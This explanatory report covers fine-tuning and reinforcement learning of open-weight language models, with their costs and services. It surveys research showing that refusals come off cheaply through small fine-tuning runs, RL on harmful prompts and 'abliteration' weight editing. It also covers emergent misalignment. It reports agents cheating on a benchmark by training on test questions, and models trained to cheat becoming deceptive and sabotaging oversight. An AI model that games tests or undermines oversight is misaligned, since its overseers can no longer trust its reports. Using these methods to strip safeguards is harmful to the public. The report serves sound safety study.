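# Access to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for open-weight language models: safety risks and competitive effects

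## What does it take to train an open-weight model further, and who can do it?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. By contrast, Anthropic keeps the weights of its closed model, Claude, on servers it controls, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it where the original developer stopped. The resulting model might handle Estonian tax questions better than the original, and it might also answer requests that the original refused.

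Training an open-weight model further is called fine-tuning. The organisation that trained and released the model is the base developer, and a person or organisation that fine-tunes it for its own purpose is a downstream developer. Downstream developers used to need specialised chips and engineers who knew how to run them, so there were few of them. Hosted training services now do most of that work for a fee, including for reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in AI reasoning and coding. Researchers disagree about how much danger this adds and whether it weakens the dominance of the largest AI companies. Both disagreements depend on what fine-tuning involves, what it costs, and who can monitor or stop it.

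### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model's weights are billions of numbers. The model takes in text as tokens (short fragments of words), runs them through a long series of multiplications by its weights, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Nobody can change a model's behavior in any general way by editing the weights by hand, so people train it instead. They present text, compute how far off the model's predictions were, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

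Pretraining is the first and usually the largest round of training, and it uses a wide range of text. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research article from Thinking Machines, a US company that sells training services. The company's Inkling 2 Small is smaller, but its initial pretraining still took 8.4 trillion tokens and 68 hours on racks of Nvidia chips, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, a 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

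A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, which teaches the model to answer questions, use tools and turn down certain requests. Post-training has narrower aims and uses smaller datasets than pretraining, but it can still take a lot of computing. 智东西 reported that the developer of Inkling 2 Small ran reinforcement learning on 2,048 GPUs (the graphics chips that do nearly all AI training) for nine days and generated more than 17 million attempts at tasks. Someone who downloads an open-weight model starts with the results of all this training and pays only for what they add.

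### Written answers and scored answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the output it should produce. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters collects a few thousand good letters, pairs each with the clinical notes it was based on, and trains the model to predict the letter token by token. The model learns to copy the faults in these letters as well as their strengths, so their quality limits the quality of its drafts.

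Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score answers but does not need written example answers, so it is attractive for tasks where people can recognise success more easily than they can produce it. The model attempts a task several times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can compare the final number in a maths solution with an answer key, or run tests on a program. A second model can grade reports or conversations against written criteria, but this is less reliable.

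A common recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper DeepSeekMath. One step of it goes as follows. The question is "What is the smallest prime number above 90?" and the model writes four answers. The first and the last arrive at 97, which is right, and the other two at 91 and 93. The scorer returns 1, 0, 0, 1. Each answer then gets an "advantage", a measure of how it did against its siblings:

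advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The training step raises the probability of each token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of each token in the two wrong ones. A cap limits how far each step can move those probabilities, and training usually also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The updated model then answers the next batch of questions.

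Nobody wrote an answer or marked where the wrong answers went wrong. In this simple version, every token in an answer gets the same credit, including those in a muddled line of reasoning that happened to end at 97.

If all four answers score the same, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *RePO* (2025), a paper on making GRPO more efficient, notes that this happens mostly on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. This kind of RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which it then trains to succeed regularly. That makes a capable pretrained model very valuable to whoever trains it next.

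Rare successes also get more weight than common ones. If one answer in 32 is correct, its advantage is about 5.6, compared with 1 for a correct answer to a question the model gets right half the time. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. In its own experiments, Thinking Machines subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. According to the textbook, practitioners sample many answers per question because each answer's advantage is measured relative to the others, and a small group gives a poor estimate. Generating answers is therefore a large part of the cost of training.

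### Training less than one per cent of the weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Most downstream developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones alongside them.

The saving is a matter of arithmetic. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves that matrix, W, alone and trains two thin ones: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together they give a matrix of the full size, which the model adds to the original:

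W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling number. B and A hold 65,536 weights each, 131,072 in all, or 0.78% of the original matrix. The 16 is the "rank". A higher rank gives the add-on more room to store what it learns, and rank 1 would need just 8,192 weights. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, *LoRA* reported 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning and a third of the GPU memory.

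Memory requirements used to prevent many people from training models. Full fine-tuning has to store each weight and a record of how to change it, often at higher numerical precision. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. Roughly speaking, anyone with the hardware to run a model can now train it with LoRA. The add-on LoRA produces is also a small file that is easy to copy and share.

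In the company's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on supervised datasets of ordinary size but did worse on very large ones, which exceeded the add-on's capacity. In RL, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, because a right-or-wrong score carries about one bit of information per answer. A run of 10,000 problems with 32 answers each yields at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 add-on for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights to store them in.

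Thinking Machines sells a LoRA-only service, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But others can easily test the claim using *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. The guide explains how to reproduce the results with free software, and puts the computing at about 67% of what full fine-tuning needs. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found very different structures. Two models can match on the task their trainer measured and still differ internally, so a matching score on a maths test is weak evidence about how they behave elsewhere.

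### Three kinds of access

What a downstream developer can do with fine-tuning depends a good deal on where the training happens. The developer can download an open-weight model and train it on its own machines, or pay a hosted service to train one. Some owners of closed models also offer a fine-tuning interface, through which the developer submits examples and gets permission to use a customised version of the model.

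| | Own machines | Hosted training service | Closed model's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the training data | The downstream developer alone | The downstream developer and the service | The downstream developer and the model's owner |
| Who holds the trained weights | The downstream developer | The service, plus the downstream developer after a download | The model's owner |
| Who can stop the work | Nobody else, once the download is complete | The service, until the customer takes the weights elsewhere | The model's owner, at any time |

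Some arrangements don't fit neatly into one column. Many people who train "on their own machines" rent the GPUs from a cloud provider, which can switch them off but can see little of what runs on them. A training service can also stop offering a model. Thinking Machines withdrew 19 models from its training service on a single day in June 2026, including six versions of Llama, according to its price list, *Models & Pricing*. A customer who had downloaded the trained weights could continue elsewhere.

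A hosted fine-tuning service can temporarily have the same control over a model as the owner of a closed model. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the company's newest model, which customers could fine-tune immediately. Customers could not download the results until the public weights were released, which was planned for a week later, after outside safety testing, so the company held every customised copy until then.

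Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) states that customers own their content and that the company never trains on it. The data still passes through the company's computers, which makes it possible to check customers. Owners of closed models can also screen training data. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) notes that training on downloaded weights bypasses any such filter, but adds that the filters may be easy to get around anyway.

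### Lower costs and shared costs

Chan and colleagues' December 2023 account of how access widens has held up well, though it predates the common use of RL on open-weight models. They wrote that research could lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability or let more people split that cost. They expected both to help malicious users along with everyone else.

LoRA is the best-known example Chan and colleagues give of a technique that makes fine-tuning cheaper. Another is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. An 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a gaming graphics card. In 2023 work cited by Chan and colleagues, combining quantisation with LoRA cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. Other techniques move part of the model from scarce GPU memory into ordinary memory, which slows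 training somewhat.

They were less sure about synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model writes. In 2023, some held that training a small model on a large model's answers improved it cheaply, while others held that the small model copied the style of the answers but little of the substance. Practice has since moved towards the first view, at least where someone filters the output. 智东西 reported that Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on task attempts by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, after screening the attempts for correctness.

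Sharing the cost looked harder. Decentralised training spreads one run over computers in different places, linked by ordinary internet connections. Conventional training works poorly over these connections because the machines must constantly exchange large updates. In the best result Chan and colleagues cited, training was 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than in a data centre, over a network 100 times slower. They also described combining separately trained models. For example, one group could train a model in a language and another could train one on a task, and the combined model would perform the task in that language.

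RL has made decentralised training more practical, because much of the work in an RL run is generating answers. A computer that generates answers needs a copy of the weights and a way to send text back, but not a fast link to the other computers. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way. Contributors in many places generated the answers on their own GPUs, and a central group of machines computed the updates to the weights. The run was therefore only partly decentralised, and whoever operated the central machines could still have ended it.

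People now share scoring programs as well. An RL environment packages a set of tasks with the program that grades them, and anyone can reuse it once it is written. Prime Intellect opened a public catalogue of environments in August 2025. kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* describes how the company's free training software, prime-rl, has since gained LoRA support for both supervised fine-tuning and RL. Thinking Machines keeps a public "cookbook" of recipes for mathematics, coding, search agents and forecasting, with separate documentation for AI coding agents. None of this was prominent in the 2023 account, and for RL it may matter more than the falling price of computing, because the scorer is the part newcomers are least able to buy.

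### Tinker

Hosted services let customers share costs. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small, separate add-on for each customer, so many customers can use one copy of a large model in memory. When Thinking Machines launched its Tinker service in October 2025, The Decoder reported that this allows several training runs to use the same hardware at once.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. Hosted fine-tuning existed before Tinker, usually on the model of "send us your data and we will train something". Tinker sells the individual operations of training and leaves the customer to combine them. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes them as building blocks, and four do most of the work. They map neatly onto the prime-number example:

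- *sample* has the model write the four answers. The customer's own program then scores them and works out the advantages.
- *forward_backward* takes the answers and advantages and computes how each weight in the add-on should change.
- *optim_step* makes the change.
- *save_state* stores the result so that the run can resume later.

According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, the customer's program runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU, and switching models takes a one-line edit. Customers can download the weights they have trained. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated at the launch that users keep roughly 90% of the control over the algorithm and avoid roughly 90% of the infrastructure trouble, VentureBeat reported. Because the work is divided this way, the scoring code stays with the customer, and Thinking Machines has to infer the purpose of the training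 from the text and numbers its service handles.

Tinker opened as a free trial with a waiting list. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement of 12 December 2025 ended the waiting list and let anyone sign up. By spring 2026, a graduate course at the University of Virginia was teaching Tinker. The course material, *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, has students start training runs from a laptop. The service began with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20 others. As of November 2026, its models range in size from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion, and they include OpenAI's gpt-oss models and several from DeepSeek.

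Competitors offer similar services. The cloud company Baseten documents a training service whose functions have the same names and whose results customers can download. Together AI's *API Reference* describes training software that has the same two central operations and supports full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. If one company turned a customer away, the customer could try another without rewriting much code.

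### What a small run costs

Tinker charges by the token, at different rates for different tasks. In November 2026, Thinking Machines listed Qwen3-8B, one of the cheapest models on Tinker, at $0.195 per million tokens for reading a question, $0.60 for writing an answer and $0.44 for training on the two together.

The maths experiment in *LoRA Without Regret* is a reasonable yardstick for a small RL run. It used 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or 320,000 answers in total. If each question is 200 tokens and each answer is 1,000, the model reads 64 million tokens, writes 320 million and trains on 384 million. On Qwen3-8B, reading costs $12, writing $192 and training $169, for a total of about $370. The total depends mainly on answer length. Models that reason at length before they answer can easily write 8,000 tokens per answer, which makes the same run cost about seven times as much.

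| Model | Weights | 1,000-token answers | 8,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $370 | $2,700 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $570 | $4,100 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $20,700 | $148,000 |

These figures cover a single run that works the first time, which few do. Practitioners normally try several learning rates (how far the weights move at each step) and discard the failed runs, so a more realistic project budget is five to ten times the table's figures. Discounts on cached questions would reduce the total slightly.

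Training on one's own hardware can be cheaper. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models, so the $370 run would cost about $90 to $190 in GPU time. Huynh writes for a company that rents out computing, and the estimate leaves out the cost of an engineer to set up the hardware. Few downstream developers have this option for the largest models, because few have machines that could hold 2.8 trillion weights.

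So a student can afford a small run on a small model, and a modest company can afford one on a very large model. Both runs are far smaller than a base developer's own RL. The yardstick run makes 320,000 attempts at short maths problems, while the RL for Inkling 2 Small used more than 17 million attempts, about 50 times as many, and some of them lasted four hours. A given improvement also takes less training as the starting models get better. In one test on investment analysis, 智东西 reported, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to reach the level its predecessor reached after 200.

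### What stays scarce

Good questions with trustworthy answers are hard to find, even in fields that seem to have plenty. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how few were available when Mantic, a forecasting company, wanted to train a model to predict numerical events. Three large forecasting sites had resolved about 848,000 numerical questions in 2026, but only 304,000 remained after removing duplicates, 6,600 after excluding sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices, and 3,900 after a final cut for quality. Mantic ended up building a system that generated another 45,000 questions from news reports.

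The company then needed tools that would show the model only what people could have known on the day of each question. Rate limits on outside data services would have made the run take around nine years, so the company built its own databases, including a searchable copy of Wikipedia's entire revision history.

Scoring was also difficult, because each question has only one outcome and the worse forecast often scores better by luck. In Mantic's simulation, an overconfident forecast beat a well-judged one 60% of the time, although the well-judged forecast was clearly better on average. A model trained on raw outcomes would therefore get a misleading signal on most questions. Mantic instead blended the real outcome with a reference forecast from several of the strongest models available, so training its cheap custom model depended on expensive general ones. The resulting model was about as accurate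 as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

In other fields, experts' time is scarce. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment firm Bridgewater to pick out the financial documents that matter to an investor. It outperformed leading general models at lower cost. The model learned from labels that the firm's experts supplied. They describe that judgement as hard to put into words or teach, so a rival with the same training budget could not simply copy the model. Both cases appeared on Thinking Machines' own site, and a seller of training services has little reason to publish its customers' failures, so the obstacles described are more informative than the scores.

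The remaining shortage is of people with the skill to choose the data, notice when a scorer is easy to fool, and tell whether a bad result comes from the idea or the settings. AI agents have begun to supply some of this skill. Rank and colleagues' *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a pretrained model, a target test and ten hours on a single GPU. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' developers had post-trained themselves. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

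By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised one small Qwen model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. This comparison and the earlier one cover different sets of models, so they do not measure the pace of improvement exactly, but the gap between agent-trained and official versions has plainly narrowed. The agent's version beat the official one at calling software functions, where a program can check each answer (93.5% against 84%), but did far worse on open-ended conversation (13.6% against 49.2%). Like people, agents seem to be held back by the lack of a good way to score work that a program cannot check.

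Open-weight models can now also do this work. Thinking Machines listed a score of 36.8% for the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash on a later version of the benchmark, so a downstream developer need not rely on a closed model for the expertise. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces practice tasks to train agents to do post-training better.

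RL still seems to be the harder part of training to hand over to an AI agent. In a demonstration that 智东西 described, Inkling 2 Small had a budget of $500 and 12 hours to fine-tune a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to predict things such as the weather and visits to Wikipedia pages. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a mistake in them, and reduced the model's prediction errors by about 15%, finishing in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. It also tried RL, but that version became overconfident and scored worse, so the agent submitted one trained on examples instead.

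## Can further training remove a model's safeguards?

Removing a model's refusals takes far less good data and reliable scoring than teaching it something new, because the model can already produce most of the answers it declines to give. Researchers have removed refusals from more than two dozen open-weight models with up to 72 billion weights, and the costs they published were under $5.

### Why refusals come off easily

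A company that serves a model from its own computers can train it to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that check questions and answers, and close the account of a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are included when someone downloads the model's weights, because the others depend on separate software and staff. Someone who runs the model on their own machine could install a filter, but a person who wants harmful answers has no reason to.

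Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has already learned subjects such as chemistry and programming. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) attributes the fragility of refusals to this order. A model that refuses to discuss a toxin still has whatever it learned about toxins in pretraining.

Refusals also depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I can't help" nearly always continues as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that standard safety training has most of its effect on these opening tokens. Further training therefore only has to make a refusing opening less likely, and the rest of the answer then draws on abilities that safety training hardly changed.

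Developers can train refusals that extend beyond the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested staged safety training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, this training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. That helps against users who get past the opening words, but it is less clear that it helps against someone who holds the weights and can keep training the model.

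*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews research that offers two further explanations. Safety training seems to depend on a sparse set of weights, which later training can easily disturb. Models also tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, because there is far more pretraining data than safety data.

Recognising a harmful request and refusing it also appear to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, cites experiments in which a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) stopped models from refusing a harmful request, but the models still registered it as harmful internally.

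### From ten examples to a single prompt

The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning interface, on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2, ten examples raised that share from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred raised it to 80%.

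OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop any of this. A second set of ten examples contained nothing harmful and passed every moderation tool the researchers tried, yet training on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 87.3%. They concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to find or write harmful answers, but RL does not. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used RL with 64 harmful prompts and no written answers to reverse the refusals of five models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The resulting models complied 96% of the time, with an average harmfulness score of 4.94 out of 5. The training probably needed little computing power, since it used far fewer prompts than the 10,000 problems in Thinking Machines' small maths run.

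In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft showed that training on a single, fairly mild prompt could remove a model's safeguards. The method worked on all 15 language models they tried, the largest of which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. That model became more compliant in every category of a standard test of harmful requests, including categories unrelated to the prompt. Kabir and Tiganj saw the same spread when they used RL to train models on eight prompts from a single category, such as deception or privacy. The models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmful compliance across 16 categories. Refusal seems to work more like a general disposition than a list of forbidden topics, so someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need training data on the subject they care about.

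These experiments used fairly small models, but larger size is unlikely to offer much protection. OpenAI used RL to remove the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights, in a test before releasing the model.

Reducing the training data from ten examples to one prompt saves a misuser very little effort, because ten examples were already easy to produce. RL matters more for its effect on the quality of the resulting model.

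### What is left of the model afterwards

A misuser needs a model that is competent as well as willing. One that agrees to write malware but can no longer program is a nuisance at most. Kabir and Tiganj compared three ways of removing refusals on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two were supervised fine-tuning and RL. The third was direct editing of the weights, which involves no training. All three brought harmful compliance to about 4.5 or more out of 5, where the original Qwen model had scored between 1 and 1.6. The scores on ordinary tests, in per cent, differed enormously:

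| | Maths, Qwen | Maths, Llama | Coding, Qwen | Coding, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.3 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 68.3 |
| After RL | 69.4 | 81.5 | 84.1 | 68.9 |
| After weight editing | 69.4 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 66.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.1 | 0.7 | 34.8 | 0.0 |

The bottom row probably makes supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. A model that scores zero on coding has been through a very damaging training run, and earlier work on removing refusals with supervised examples reported little loss of ability. The rows for RL and weight editing are more important because they show that a model can become compliant without becoming stupid. RL did lower Llama's scores on a test of truthfulness, from 55 to 45, and on a test of social bias, from 64 to 49, but neither loss would matter to someone who wants help with an attack.

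The models also differed in whether they still classified harmful requests as harmful. The RL-trained models rated the requests as serious policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse, and then complied anyway. When the researchers added an instruction to think about safety before answering, the RL-trained Qwen model's harmfulness score fell from 4.99 to 1.53 and Llama's from 4.98 to 2.56. The instruction barely changed the supervised versions' scores. A misuser would leave the instruction out, but it could help a company using a modified model without knowing its history.

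Such a company might also try to put the refusals back. Kabir and Tiganj tried this by restoring the original model's internal refusal signal, which worked well on the edited models, partly on the RL-trained ones and hardly at all on the supervised ones. Another option is retraining. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four models and found that the best method for removing safety was different from the best one for restoring it, and that restoring it made the models less useful.

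### Removing refusals without any training

The weight editing in the table comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in each model depended on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing the pattern stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including one model that declined to list the health benefits of yoga. They could make the suppression permanent by editing the weights directly, without a training run or examples of harmful answers, a technique practitioners call "abliteration".

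The edit cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school maths. Its truthfulness score dropped by 2.3 points, and the other models showed similar small drops.

The same experiments tested the edited models with and without a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that whoever runs a model places ahead of every conversation. Llama-2's default system prompt included safety guidelines. The edited 70-billion-weight Llama-2 complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests with that prompt in place, compared with 62.9% without it, but anyone running the model can remove this safeguard by deleting the prompt. For the edited 72-billion-weight Qwen model, a system prompt made almost no difference (78.0% with it and 79.2% without).

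*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal and found that they correspond to distinct patterns, some of which remain after an edit removes one of them. This finding corrects the earlier theory of a single pattern but offers little practical reassurance, because Kabir and Tiganj's edited models were still almost fully compliant.

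Abliteration is the main objection to focusing controls on access to training. Even if every training service turned away every suspicious customer, anyone who had downloaded a model of moderate size could still use abliteration to strip its refusals for a few dollars. Arditi and colleagues made a similar argument in defence of publishing their method. They wrote that fine-tuning could already remove refusals, so a simpler way of doing it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models."

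The objection doesn't apply to closed models with a fine-tuning interface, because their customers cannot edit the weights. It is also weaker for the largest open-weight models, which few people have the hardware to edit. For most open-weight models, however, restricting access to training doesn't preserve refusals, so the case for restricting it has to rest on what training can add.

### Losing safeguards by accident

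Most people who fine-tune a model don't intend to remove its safeguards, but fine-tuning can weaken them anyway. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and then repeated the harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. The increases with Dolly were slightly smaller. Careless training settings weakened the safeguards further, and mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 19.7%.

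The researchers give the example of a school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils and assumes that the original safeguards still hold. Staff would test whether the chatbot explains photosynthesis well but might never ask it how to make a weapon, so a pupil could be the first to discover that it answers. Microsoft therefore advises developers to run safety tests alongside the usual ability tests whenever they adapt a model.

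RL may weaken a model's safeguards less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) used RL to train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding, and found that the models kept their safeguards on five safety benchmarks. The paper links this to the penalty RL usually includes for drifting from the original model. It also cites earlier studies in which RL did weaken safeguards, so the result may not hold for every kind of task.

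Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most effective way to remove refusals on purpose, but also the least likely to remove them by accident. A plausible reason is that RL mostly changes the behavior that the score measures. A score for correct sums doesn't reward the model for changing how it responds to a request for a bomb recipe. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate everything about its examples, including the absence of refusals across thousands of them.

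### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also unexpectedly make a model give malicious answers to people who did not ask for them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. On a set of eight questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

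Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully on unrelated questions, an effect that differs from the removal of refusals. The insecure-code models mostly still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broadly harmful behavior. The implied motive also seems to matter. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, the trained model behaved normally on the standard test questions.

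Betley and colleagues cite follow-up work that also found the effect in open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. In two of the three families, it grew with model size. Even a rank-1 LoRA add-on is enough to cause it. It is harder to say how often the effect happens outside the laboratory, because most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic and the researchers caution that their questions may not predict real harm.

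OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. In pretraining, a model is trained on many texts by and about unpleasant characters and learns to imitate them. Training on bad answers strengthens these imitations, because imitating a villain makes bad answers more likely, and the model then imitates villains in other conversations too. The researchers found an internal "toxic persona" feature that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Turning up single features made normal models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and turning them down brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories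 about villains and domination.

Bad training data can cause emergent misalignment, and a bad scorer in reinforcement learning may have a similar effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's researchers found that models trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A downstream developer whose scorer is easy to fool could therefore end up with a model that is less safe as well as bad at the task.

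The damage looks surprisingly easy to repair. OpenAI's researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, brought the figure to 0.5%. The researchers warned that other kinds of misalignment might be harder to repair. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that retraining a model that handles both images and text on harmless data recovered only part of the safety alignment it had lost in narrow training.

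Some of the apparent repair may also depend on how researchers test the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The retrained model passed the standard tests, but misaligned answers were about ten times as common when questions were formatted like the original coding tasks. Even then, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, so the repair had mostly worked.

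Mixing good data with bad from the start worked much less well. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of the same questions in the coding format. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers saw the same hidden effect in the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 after mixing insecure code into its training data.

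A downstream developer's data is more likely to look like these mixtures than like 6,000 examples that are all bad. Standard safety tests could easily miss the problem, so the developer would also need to test the model with prompts that resemble the training data.

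## Can further training add dangerous capabilities?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it better at anything, but someone with more money and skill could also try to train dangerous abilities into it. The two best-documented cases had very different results. In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make one of the company's open-weight models as good at hacking as possible, but its hacking barely improved. A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai trained an existing model further and more than doubled its ability to write working attacks.

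### Elicitation and new ability

Training can raise a model's test score either by teaching it something it could not do before or by making it do reliably what it used to do only occasionally, which researchers call elicitation. A single score doesn't show which happened. Suppose a model solves a certain maths problem once in every 200 tries. Anyone who tests it once will probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem, yet over 256 tries it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once. If RL then raises its success rate to one in two, the model will seem to have learned something new, although it could already produce the solution.

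Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. It measures reliability when k is 1 and comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all when k is in the hundreds. If further training only makes a model more reliable, the original model should catch up as k grows.

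In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. RL had concentrated the models' attempts on approaches that usually worked, and they no longer solved some problems they had rarely solved before. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

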